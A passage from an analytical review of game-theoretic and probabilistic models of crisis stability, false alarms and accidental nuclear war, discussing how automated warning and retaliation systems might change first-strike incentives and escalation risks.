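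Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other side's chance rises. A fault then adds one point to A's chance. B adds half a point in response, A adds a quarter, B an eighth, and so on. The process settles with A's chance 1.33 points higher and B's 0.67 points higher. If each side responds with 0.9 points instead, A's chance ends up 5.3 points higher. At 1.1 points, each increase is larger than the last, and the process stops only when the probabilities can rise no further.

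For the pair to be stable, the product of the two responses must be below 1. Richardson's condition for stability has the same form, since ab > kl means that the product of k/a and l/b is below 1. In both models, a less reactive side can compensate for a more reactive one. If A responds with two points for every one of B's, the pair is still stable as long as B responds with less than half a point for every one of A's.

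Each government in this model picks the best setting for its own system given the other's current setting, but does not foresee that the other will respond. This assumption is odd for a government but fairly describes software that adjusts its alert level to the latest reading of the enemy's, unless somebody has programmed it to look further ahead.

### An idea from economics

Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traced Schelling's test for stability to the models of national income that Schelling built in the 1940s as a Keynesian economist. If a government spends an extra 100 million dollars and everyone who receives money spends 80 per cent of it, the first recipients spend 80 million, the next spend 64 million, and so on, until total spending has risen by 500 million. The multiplier is the ratio of the total rise to the initial spending, in this case five. It is finite only if people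 spend less than they receive. In 1946 Schelling described an economy without a finite multiplier as "explosive", and in 1958 he used the same word for a pair of rivals whose fears keep growing.

Wilson argues that this origin matters because strategists came to treat stability as a property of weapons. Most now associate it with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Wilson finds that Schelling knew little or nothing of that idea when he wrote the 1958 paper. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had long argued for protecting American bombers, adopted the word "stability" within months, and Schelling then adopted Wohlstetter's emphasis on protection. Keynesians had assumed that the economy was basically stable, and Wilson suggests that Schelling carried a similar confidence over to deterrence, though Schelling never acknowledged the connection.

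A borrowed equation can still fit, so the history doesn't show that the model is wrong. Wilson's reconstruction does show, however, that the model's kind of stability may be worth little. Wilson chose simple illustrative values to draw a graph that Schelling had described but never drawn. With these values, the two sides settle at a stable point where each has a 40 to 70 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. The point is stable only in the sense that a further small disturbance would die out.

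Schelling saw that both sides could do better by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive, but nobody can verify compliance with such an agreement. An inspector can count radars, but the chance of a mistaken attack also depends on how long the other side will wait to be sure a warning is real. In an automated force, that wait depends largely on a software setting, which an officer could change right after the inspector leaves.

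Schelling therefore preferred measures that a rival can see. One such measure is for a side to make its own surprise attacks visibly less effective. In his simple game, suppose that B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking senselessly. Waiting is then worth 0.1 to A and attacking 0.2, so A attacks, B anticipates this, and both end up with 0. If A were plainly unable to surprise anyone, attacking would be worth nothing to it, so it would wait, and both sides would gain from A's weakness. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault, and he argues that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

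### How likely an attack must seem

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, turned the problem into a threshold that an analyst can calculate. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called it the critical risk. It is the probability of an enemy attack at which a side is indifferent between waiting and striking:

critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

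Suppose a side loses nothing if neither side attacks, 100 if it is struck first and 60 if it strikes first. The critical risk is 60/100, so the side strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If it would lose only 20 by striking first, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The side then strikes on weaker evidence, even if it is no more hostile to its rival and no more eager for war, because it loses less by striking mistakenly.

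A crisis can lower the critical risk without any change in the weapons, because it can make the no-war outcome worse. If a side is losing a limited war or expects to make a humiliating concession, that outcome may be a loss of 10. With a loss of 20 from striking first, the critical risk is then (20 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 11 per cent.

Ellsberg used the formula to criticise a plan to place American medium-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add little to Soviet losses from striking first, because a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them, but they would greatly increase Soviet losses from an American first strike. With invented figures, the Soviet loss from striking first might rise from 60 to 62 and the loss from being struck first from 75 to 100. The Soviet critical risk would then fall from 80 to 62 per cent, so the Soviet Union would need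 less evidence of an impending attack to strike first. It would also have more reason to expect an attack, because the missiles would make a first strike more attractive to the United States.

Missiles on submarines reduce the incentive to strike first. Because they survive to retaliate, they make the outcome of striking first worse for the enemy, but they add much less to what their owner could gain from a surprise attack. If striking first is as bad as being struck, the critical risk is 100 per cent and a side has no reason to strike even when an enemy attack seems certain. Ellsberg thought that Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low.

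By the same reasoning, with the scores assumed earlier, each of the two hostile fleets does better by firing than by waiting if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to fire. An officer makes this calculation, at least implicitly, when setting the level of confidence at which a ship's system may engage.

### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Ellsberg's formula takes the value of peace as given, but governments can change it by negotiating. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they would ever fail to agree, since war destroys things the two sides could have divided. One of his answers concerns the advantage of attacking first.

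Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B attacks first. Let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side, as fractions of the value of whatever is in dispute. A will keep the peace only if it gets a share of at least p_f − c_A, which is what it could expect from attacking. B will keep the peace only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. There is no share that satisfies both if

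p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

The first mover's gain in the chance of winning is then greater than the combined costs of war.

Suppose war costs each side 0.15 of the value of a disputed territory, or 0.3 in total. If striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.55, the gain of 0.1 is less than the total cost. A needs at least 40 per cent of the territory and B will concede up to 60 per cent, so both would accept any share for A in that range. If striking first raises A's chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain of 0.6 exceeds the total cost. A now needs at least 65 per cent, but B will concede no more than 35 per cent. Both would still prefer an even split to fighting on equal terms, but each would break that agreement to strike first.

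Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Repeated interaction often sustains cooperation, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. It doesn't help here, because the victim of a first strike may not survive to punish the attacker.

The condition applies only to one kind of offensive advantage. If attacking costs less than defending but is no more likely to succeed, the range of possible agreements shrinks but the commitment problem does not arise. If technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care most about survival. The claim that AI "favours the attacker" is therefore too general to establish whether AI makes a crisis less stable.

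Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. In July 1914 Europe's leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that month. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of possible agreements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous. In our example with a gain of 0.1, the range is 20 percentage points wide, compared with 30 if going first made no difference.

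Powell (2006) argued that attacks to seize a first-strike advantage and preventive wars against a rising rival are instances of the same general problem, caused by large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. The gunslingers fit this description because each is strong while he can still draw first and much weaker a moment later. In this account, a crisis is stable only if no shift is so large and quick that a side would rather fight than live through it. Bargaining can often compensate for a slow decline over ten years, but it is hard to see what concession could compensate a fleet for a disadvantage that will arrive in the next minute.

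### The stability index and its critics

In the 1980s, analysts at RAND applied this reasoning to real arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. The paper defines a situation as stable if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

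Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, detailed an index of this type in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997). The index divides the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second. Each cost combines the damage a side suffers with its failure to damage the enemy, weighted by how much it cares about that failure. An index near 1 means that striking first brings little benefit, and the incentive to do so grows as the index falls further below 1.

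In one of Canavan's examples, both sides have 1,000 vulnerable missiles with three warheads each, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The index is about 0.6, compared with close to 1 when each missile carries one warhead. It is lower with three warheads because an attacker can threaten three enemy missiles with each missile it fires, whereas an attacker with single warheads must fire at least one missile for every one it destroys.

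Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also warned that cutting both arsenals would do little for stability and might reduce it, because weapon types and basing mattered more than the total number of weapons. Two years later, Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, still judged stability "currently robust", but concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. A defence that could not stop a full first strike might still cope with weakened retaliation from a country that had already been hit, so an attacker could expect less damage in return for striking first. Defences that protect only the retaliating weapons do not have this effect.

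The index depends on someone's estimate of what leaders value, which is a serious weakness. Canavan acknowledges that the weights rest on such an estimate and notes that the costs could equally well be combined in other ways. The method is more useful for comparing two sets of forces than for estimating the probability of a war.

Davis (1989), of RAND, argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that analysts gave too much prominence to the vulnerability of weapons, because leaders close to a first strike would feel compelled more than tempted. To study how they might reach that decision, Davis wrote short scenarios, searched the psychological literature for known errors in reasoning, and arranged the results as a tree of possible conclusions. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation, fatalism, and what he called dangerous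 ideas: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that striking second would be much worse.

Davis presents this work as a think piece and concedes that nobody can validate such models empirically. His best argument is that people under stress ignore small probabilities, build up the option they already favour, and see their opponent as purely malevolent. He also lists reasons for optimism, including political leaders' scepticism about technical military calculations and their enormous reluctance to risk even a small part of their country.

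His objection is closer to Ellsberg's view than it looks. A leader who is certain that the enemy will attack puts the probability at 100 per cent, so raising the critical risk from 20 to 90 per cent makes no difference, because 100 per cent exceeds both thresholds. The reason to strike would disappear only if forces were so secure that striking first brought no benefit, and a desperate leader might not believe that either. Calculated incentives matter most to leaders who are unsure what the enemy will do.

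Automation changes the force of this objection but doesn't remove it. Software that compares a probability with a threshold has no emotions, but officers may set that threshold during a crisis, when they are already convinced that war is coming. Their fatalism will then affect the software's decisions until the threshold is changed. Software also lacks the reluctance that Davis relies on in political leaders, unless someone builds an equivalent into its rules. Davis had a similar worry about leaders delegating decisions to military commanders, who might think mainly of accomplishing their mission and have poorer information.

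### Where machine speed enters

None of the thresholds contains a term for time. Ellsberg's critical risk is the same whether a leader has a month or ten seconds, and Fearon's condition compares chances of winning with costs. Speed can matter only by changing the quantities in these formulas or by removing options that the models assume are available.

The advantage of moving first depends on how quickly an attack disables its target compared with how quickly the target can reply. A missile that appears over the radar horizon arrives about 90 seconds later. If the target ship needs five minutes to launch its own missiles, the attack may destroy them in their tubes, but an automated system that can launch them in ten seconds will do so before the attack arrives, and the attacker gains much less from surprise. In Fearon's terms, faster replies might reduce the gain from 0.6 to 0.1, which would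 make a peaceful bargain possible again when the costs of war total 0.3. Faster attacks would have the opposite effect. If both sides speed up attacks and replies equally, whether the gain rises or falls depends on which of the two had been the bottleneck.

Uncrewed weapons may also lower the costs of war if the two sides expect to lose machines instead of sailors. People easily confuse this effect with that of speed. If total costs are only 0.05, even a gain of 0.1 from striking first leaves no agreement that both sides will keep.

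Certain retaliation makes striking first less attractive. If the attacker's expected loss from striking first rises from 20 to 60, while its loss from being struck stays at 100, its critical risk (the probability of being attacked above which it does better to strike first) rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Automating retaliation can therefore make a crisis more stable. Models of commitment address whether a rival believes that the retaliation is automatic. A force can make retaliation certain by firing before it is hit, which requires speed, or by surviving the hit, which does not. Davis warned that a doctrine of prompt retaliation could create pressure to pre-empt, because commanders who doubt that they can launch in time under attack will want to launch earlier. A submarine that can retaliate a day later gives the same protection against a first strike without requiring a quick launch.

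Ellsberg compares striking now with waiting, but in a real crisis a side may wait a minute, learn more and then decide. A hypothetical case illustrates the value of this option. Suppose striking first brings a loss of 20 and being struck brings a loss of 100. A commander thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy is about to attack, which is above the critical risk of 20 per cent. The commander should therefore strike if there will be no later chance to decide.

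Suppose, however, that one more minute would reveal the truth. If the enemy is harmless, nobody fires and the loss is zero. If the enemy is attacking, which has a probability of 0.3, the commander can still strike first, at a loss of 20, unless the attack lands within that minute, when the loss is 100. If x is the chance that it lands that soon, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × [100x + 20(1 − x)], or 6 + 24x. This is less than 20, the loss from striking now, as long as x is below about 58 per cent. The commander's best choice therefore depends on how fast an attack would probably land, even when the weapons, fears and possible losses stay the same.

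Here too, machine speed can raise or lower x. Faster enemy weapons raise it, while faster analysis on the commander's own side lowers it by shortening the wait, provided the analysis answers the question. A computer can identify a radar echo in a second, but finding out what the other government intends may take an hour or require a telephone call.

Communication matters when two fleets each want to fire only if the other is going to. Fearon thinks that rivals should easily solve a problem like this by talking, which seems right for governments that have a day to do so. When two automated systems will decide within thirty seconds, they can rely only on what the governments arranged beforehand.

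Schelling also let his players take turns, with a small risk of a senseless attack at each turn. In his simple game, a rational player attacks on the first turn if the total risk ahead exceeds 50 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per decision and each side decides once an hour, the total over a week is about 15 per cent and both sides wait. If they decide once a minute, the total passes 50 per cent in less than twelve hours, so a rational player attacks on the first turn.

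This result depends on where the risk comes from, because more decisions per hour are dangerous in this model only when each one brings its own risk of error. Software can misclassify a contact each time it examines one, so more frequent decisions create more chances for error. The risk that a mutinous officer will fire without orders accumulates by the hour, however often the computer runs. Schelling shows that if the total risk stays fixed, dividing the crisis into more turns changes nothing.

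In the warning model, as in Richardson's equations, speed alone does not determine whether fear settles or keeps growing. Wilson notes that Schelling left rates of adjustment out of the model. Automation raises the product of the two responses above 1 only if it makes each response stronger as well as faster, for example because designers choose a more sensitive rule when they expect to have less time.

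A model in Canavan's *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (2001) suggests that uncertainty about which side will be able to strike first can keep the peace. Two equal nuclear forces must decide whether to enter a confrontation before they know which of them will have that chance. In one example, a side loses 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it strikes second and 0.38 if it stays out. A side that was sure of striking first would therefore enter. With even odds, its expected loss from entering is about 0.54, so it stays out. It enters only if it is more than 88 per cent sure of striking first.

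Two forces with equally fast machines might remain in this uncertain range. If one side's machines were reliably faster and its leaders knew it, that side could leave the range. An advantage of half a second might be enough if it decided who fires first every time. Uncertainty also discourages a government from seeking a confrontation, but this protection ends once a confrontation has started and one side finds that it can strike first, which it does in Canavan's example.

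### How often fear has started wars

Wars that begin because one side expects an imminent attack appear to be rare, though they would be common if first-strike incentives were as powerful as the models allow. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three wars between states since 1816 as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in these, fear of an imminent attack was not the only motive.

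Fearon likewise considers preventive motives more common historically. In these cases, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It has months or years to decide, so a faster weapon makes less difference to it.

Reiter attributes the rarity of preemptive wars partly to the political damage of attacking first. In October 1973, Israel's government learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. It decided not to strike first, largely because it feared losing American support, and accepted a serious military disadvantage. In Ellsberg's formula, political damage lowers the payoff from striking first, and it can raise the critical risk to 100 per cent even when the weapons give the attacker an advantage.

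This is good evidence against the idea that governments slide easily into pre-emptive war. Anyone who claims that automation will make such wars common needs to explain which existing restraints it removes. A government that still decides for itself whether to go to war will care about its allies, even if missiles become faster.

The evidence is much weaker for exchanges that begin below the level of war. Reiter counted wars, so his figures leave out a ship that fired because its captain expected an attack, unless a war followed. Israel's ministers also had hours to consider how Washington would react. An automated system has seconds, and American opinion will affect its decision only if its rules already reflect that opinion, for instance by forbidding it to fire at a ship that has not fired. Such a rule would build the political restraint into the machine, but its side would sometimes take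 the first hit. Whether officers will accept that risk depends largely on how much of the fleet would survive the hit.

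## Models of false alarms and accidental war

An officer who won't wait to be hit first has to fire on a warning, so it matters a great deal how often warnings are right. Because real attacks are so rare, even an excellent detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Models of accidental war start from this problem, then add the time people have to check an alarm and, in some cases, how the other side reacts to any action the alarm triggers.

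### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks that a warning system makes. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In ten million checks, it will detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by how many times likelier an alarm is during an attack than without one. Here that factor is 0.99/0.001, or 990. The alarm is strong evidence of an attack, but it raises the odds only from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 101.

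A second sensor that is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first sensor's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors report an attack, they would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

A crisis changes these figures even if the sensors stay the same. If it raises the chance that an attack is under way to 1 in every 1,000 checks, a single alarm is right about half the time. A side with a critical risk of 20 per cent would ignore that alarm in calm times but strike in the crisis. Its belief that an attack is more likely has much the same effect as confirmation from a second sensor, and that belief may be mistaken.

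Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack leaves leaders less time to decide. Under typical values in the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), US leaders have about 20 minutes to decide on a response to land-based missiles if one type of sensor is enough, and about 15 if both satellites and radar must report the attack. Five minutes is a small loss for an increase from 1 to 91 per cent. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, however, leaders have about three minutes with one type of sensor and effectively none with two.

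A warship with 90 seconds' notice of a missile could wait ten seconds for an infrared camera to confirm what the radar has found, but not much longer. Faster processing helps only if it brings in new evidence. A radar that scans the same patch of sea clutter a thousand times in a second doesn't produce a thousand independent observations.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled an intelligence analyst who updates the probability of an attack as signals arrive, some of them correlated, but must leave enough time for a response. They illustrated the model with the attack on Pearl Harbor. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, had earlier compared four policies for US nuclear forces, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after impact. For each policy, they calculated the probability of launching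 by mistake and the probability of being unable to respond to a real attack.

### When both sensors share a flaw

The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second. The number of false double alarms then rises from about 10 to about 110, and a double alarm is right only 47 per cent of the time. If every cause of a false alarm in the first sensor also sets off the second, the second adds no information and the figure falls back to 1 per cent.

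American warning centres had false alarms in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, their screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, explains that a technician had put a training tape into a computer, which sent the simulated attack to the main warning centres, so the matching displays at several centres all came from one source.

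On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Satellites and radars detected no missiles, but the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first display. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records an almost identical warning on 6 June, when some crews again started their engines.

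NORAD talking points published by the National Security Archive attributed these warnings, and an earlier one in May, to a bad chip on a transmitter. NORAD was using the same computer configuration all three times. Fortunately, the faulty equipment sent different numbers to different command posts at different times, which suggested an error. The flaw would have been harder to spot if it had sent everyone the same plausible number.

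Machine learning could introduce another kind of shared flaw. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated nuclear attacks. If two programs learned from the same simulations, they could misjudge an unfamiliar event in the same way, even if one analyzed satellite images and the other radar.

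The best-known false alarm came from a single system, the Soviet Oko satellites, which reported five American missiles in 1983 (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. If only one real attack in a hundred would look like that, while false alarms commonly do, the small number of missiles lowers the odds that the attack is real by a factor of about a hundred. A program could make the same inference only if its designers had thought of it or its training had covered it.

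A human check is most useful when the person has independent evidence and permission to act on it. Petrov is often cited as proof that a person must stay in the loop. American officers were also in the loop in June 1980, but they followed a procedure that treated the screen as a warning even though they could see that satellite and radar data showed no attack.

### Fault trees for nuclear war

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends this kind of analysis for nuclear deterrence because it can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

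The most detailed published example for false alarms is by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Their tree follows the American procedure, which had three stages:

1. One sensor reports a possible launch, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference. Between 1977 and 1983 this happened 43 to 255 times a year.
2. If a second type of sensor confirms the report, senior commanders join a Threat Assessment Conference. There were either none or two of these a year.
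3. If confidence is high, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. The United States is not known to have ever held one.

Events that must all happen are joined by AND, and their probabilities are multiplied. Alternative routes to war are joined by OR, and their rates are added. To illustrate with round numbers, if there is one second-stage alarm a year, 3 per cent of such alarms reach the president, and the president launches in a third of those cases, this route leads to war at a rate of 1 per cent a year.

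Commanders accept weaker evidence of an attack during a crisis, which adds another route to accidental war. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave satellites, radar and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Even the unexplained loss of a sensor could count as evidence. The rule is flawed in Bayesian terms, because intelligence that an attack is likely can't confirm that a particular blip is a missile.

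The fault tree therefore treats a first-stage alarm in a crisis as dangerous if officers can't resolve it in time. If they need y minutes on average to identify a false alarm and have w minutes before leaders must decide, the chance that it is still unresolved is

e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues take 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. With 20 minutes to decide, about 0.3 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved. With 3.25 minutes, their typical value for a submarine-launched missile approaching the United States, 40 per cent would remain unresolved. They assume Russian leaders would have effectively no time to decide when facing a submarine-launched missile, so nearly all such false alarms would remain unresolved.

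The formula depends only on the ratio of w to y. If computers identified false alarms in one minute instead of 3.5, the share of alarms still unresolved after 3.25 minutes would fall from 40 to 4 per cent. If faster weapons also cut the time for a decision to about 56 seconds, the share unresolved by that deadline would return to 40 per cent. In this model, speed is dangerous when weapons speed up proportionally more than checking does. Barrett and colleagues assumed that alarms are resolved at a constant rate, more for mathematical convenience than on the basis of data.

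Earlier models concentrated on crises. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that under a policy of launch on warning, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh (1985), in a thesis titled *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found accidental war improbable if leaders waited for two types of sensor to confirm an attack, and significantly more likely if they didn't. Marsh also criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every first-stage conference as a false alarm, although many concerned real Soviet test launches. He also objected to its assumption that an unresolved alarm leads automatically to retaliation.

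Barrett and colleagues' model lets leaders decide not to launch after an alarm. It puts the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at 2 per cent on average, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

These numbers deserve little weight, mainly because of the last step in the tree, the decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile, and Russia did not launch. For calm periods, the researchers start by treating every probability of launch as equally likely and then update on this one case, which gives an average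 of one third. For crises they had no cases, so the average stays at one half. Both averages reflect the starting assumption more than evidence about how presidents would decide. The 37 years without such a war add little evidence, since they would rule out only models that put the annual risk above about 8 per cent. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust ranges and trends more than particular values.

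The comparisons are more useful. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that warning times matched those for land-based missiles, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, or from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent if the danger exists only during crises. The whole reduction comes from the longer warning time, because the calculation assumes no change in the sensors' accuracy or the leaders' judgment. Keeping both forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the risk, provided that neither side could tell when the other was off alert and therefore when to strike.

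Barrett and colleagues also assume that false alarms occur independently and that the probability of a crisis doesn't depend on what either side does. In the model, an American alarm never puts Soviet or Russian forces on alert, and one false alarm doesn't make another more likely.

### Chains of errors

A false alarm becomes more dangerous when the response to it gives the other side something real to detect. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a US disarmament group, describes a sequence in which one side raises its readiness while it checks an alarm, and the other detects this and takes precautions. The first side then treats those precautions as independent evidence that the alarm was genuine, even though the false alarm caused them.

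A simple model shows how far such errors spread. Suppose each hostile act triggers r further acts on average. One initial error leads to r acts, which lead to r² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

The expected total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. It is infinite when r is 1 or more. Small changes in r matter most just below 1, where an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total to 20.

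Chain lengths vary widely around the average. If further acts occur at random and independently, 41 per cent of chains with r = 0.9 end with the first error, while a few grow very long. Even at r = 1.2, about 69 per cent of chains die out and 31 per cent grow without end. Richardson's equations have no such element of chance, so above their threshold any upward push on both sides leads to a runaway. With error chains, a dangerous pair of systems could pass through several incidents without runaway escalation, and commanders could wrongly conclude that the systems were safe.

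A human check lowers r, the average number of replies each act provokes, only if it comes before the reply. If r is 1.2 and officers cancel half of all replies before they are sent, r falls to 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5 acts. Cancelling just over one reply in six would bring r below 1. But if ten rounds of replies go out before an officer recognises the error, an average of about 32 acts will have occurred. Reviewing them afterwards may stop the chain from growing, but it doesn't undo the acts or remove the other side's reasons for answering them.

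Bereanu's early model, as Marsh summarises it, linked the American warning and launch systems to their Soviet counterparts in an automatic chain, so that a false alarm in one system set off the next until there was a nuclear war. Marsh replied that models like this one left out the people placed throughout the warning system to interrupt such a sequence. That is still a good answer for nuclear launch. It is weaker for ships and aircraft that are allowed to fire in self-defence without asking anyone, because their actual rules are closer to the links Bereanu assumed.

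A constant r is also a simplification. Real acts differ in size, and after a few of them both sides may lower their standard of evidence, as NORAD did in a crisis. That would raise r as the chain grows. Governments may also become more careful if they have time to see what is happening, which would lower r.

### Longer wars, faster wars

The longer a conventional war lasts, the more opportunities there are for an error to turn it nuclear. Schram (2025) built a model of deterrence on this idea in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. A nuclear-armed challenger and a nuclear-armed defender dispute something that matters to them but isn't worth a deliberate nuclear strike. If they fight, the war can end conventionally or in an unintended nuclear exchange.

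Each ending has a hazard rate, which is its chance of happening in the next short interval, expressed per unit of time. The nuclear hazard is n. The conventional hazard is α/[p(1 − p)], where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars tend to end. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, evenly matched wars last longest. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

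n / [n + α/(p(1 − p))]

Suppose n is 0.01 a month and α is 0.025. A war between evenly matched sides then lasts about nine months on average and has a 9 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about three and a half months and the nuclear risk is 3.5 per cent. Schram uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 with overwhelming force, although restraint might have seemed the safer way to avoid a wider war.

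In the formula, automation would reduce the nuclear risk if it shortened wars by raising α alone. With α ten times as large, the even war would end in about a month and its nuclear risk would be 1 per cent. But if automation multiplies both α and n by ten, the risk stays at 9 per cent and any nuclear exchange comes sooner. Wars in this model are short because they are lopsided, and two forces that automate equally remain evenly matched. Schram also lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise n, and leaves to future research the case in which rapid decisions increase the risk of escalation.

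The model also assumes that the nuclear hazard is constant throughout the war and that neither side can make a new decision once fighting starts. Both assumptions suit a long war better than a fast one. If machines destroyed command centres and radars in the first hour, much of the nuclear danger might come in that hour, and ending the war a week earlier would do little to reduce it. Horowitz describes another way speed could raise n. Governments that fear losing a conventional war before they can make a considered decision may adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

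In Schram's model, a higher risk of accident, n, makes war less likely because both sides expect to do worse if they fight. Automation that made accidents more likely could therefore prevent some wars while making each remaining one more dangerous. Determining which effect is larger would require figures for n, which nobody has.

### Trust in the machine

All these models take the degree of delegation as given, although governments can delegate less if they distrust their systems. Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends on time, uncertainty and confidence, and that pessimists and optimists may be right at different stages. At first, people tend to expect too much of a new technology and rely on it too heavily. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

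Caution therefore isn't guaranteed at the start, when the systems are least reliable. Distrust may limit delegation in the second stage, and Horowitz suggests that a little of it could offset over-reliance on machines that detect missiles. But officers who ignore a good system may not notice when it identifies a false alarm. If faster analysis could cut the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to one, refusing to use it would leave the risk unchanged.

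Horowitz expects the strongest restraint on automation to be a government's confidence that its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. A government with that confidence gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to automate, and Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. If this is right, the governments with the least time to check an alarm will also be the most inclined to remove human checks.

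Horowitz presents these stages as a conceptual model and acknowledges that there isn't yet evidence to test it for nuclear forces. The model's last stage may be especially hard to reach in nuclear warning. Officers can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms, but not how well it would detect a real nuclear attack, because none has occurred. Naval and air defences get more practice, particularly in wartime, so trust in them could come to match their reliability sooner.

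## Models of automated retaliation as a commitment

A government may want a machine that retaliates without human approval, even though it will sometimes retaliate by mistake. A threat does little to deter an enemy who expects the government to back down, and the government cannot back down if nobody can switch the machine off. Game theorists call this commitment, meaning that a side gives up the ability to change its response later so that others believe its threat or promise.

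### Why a government might give up its veto

Suppose a challenger considers seizing a defender's island. It gains 10 if nobody resists and loses 100 in a war. The defender loses 10 by giving up the island and 100 in a war. Once the challenger has landed, a defender who can still choose will accept the loss of 10. The challenger foresees this and lands, whatever the defender threatened beforehand.

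Now suppose the defender installs a machine that responds to a landing by starting the war with probability p. The challenger's expected gain from landing is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

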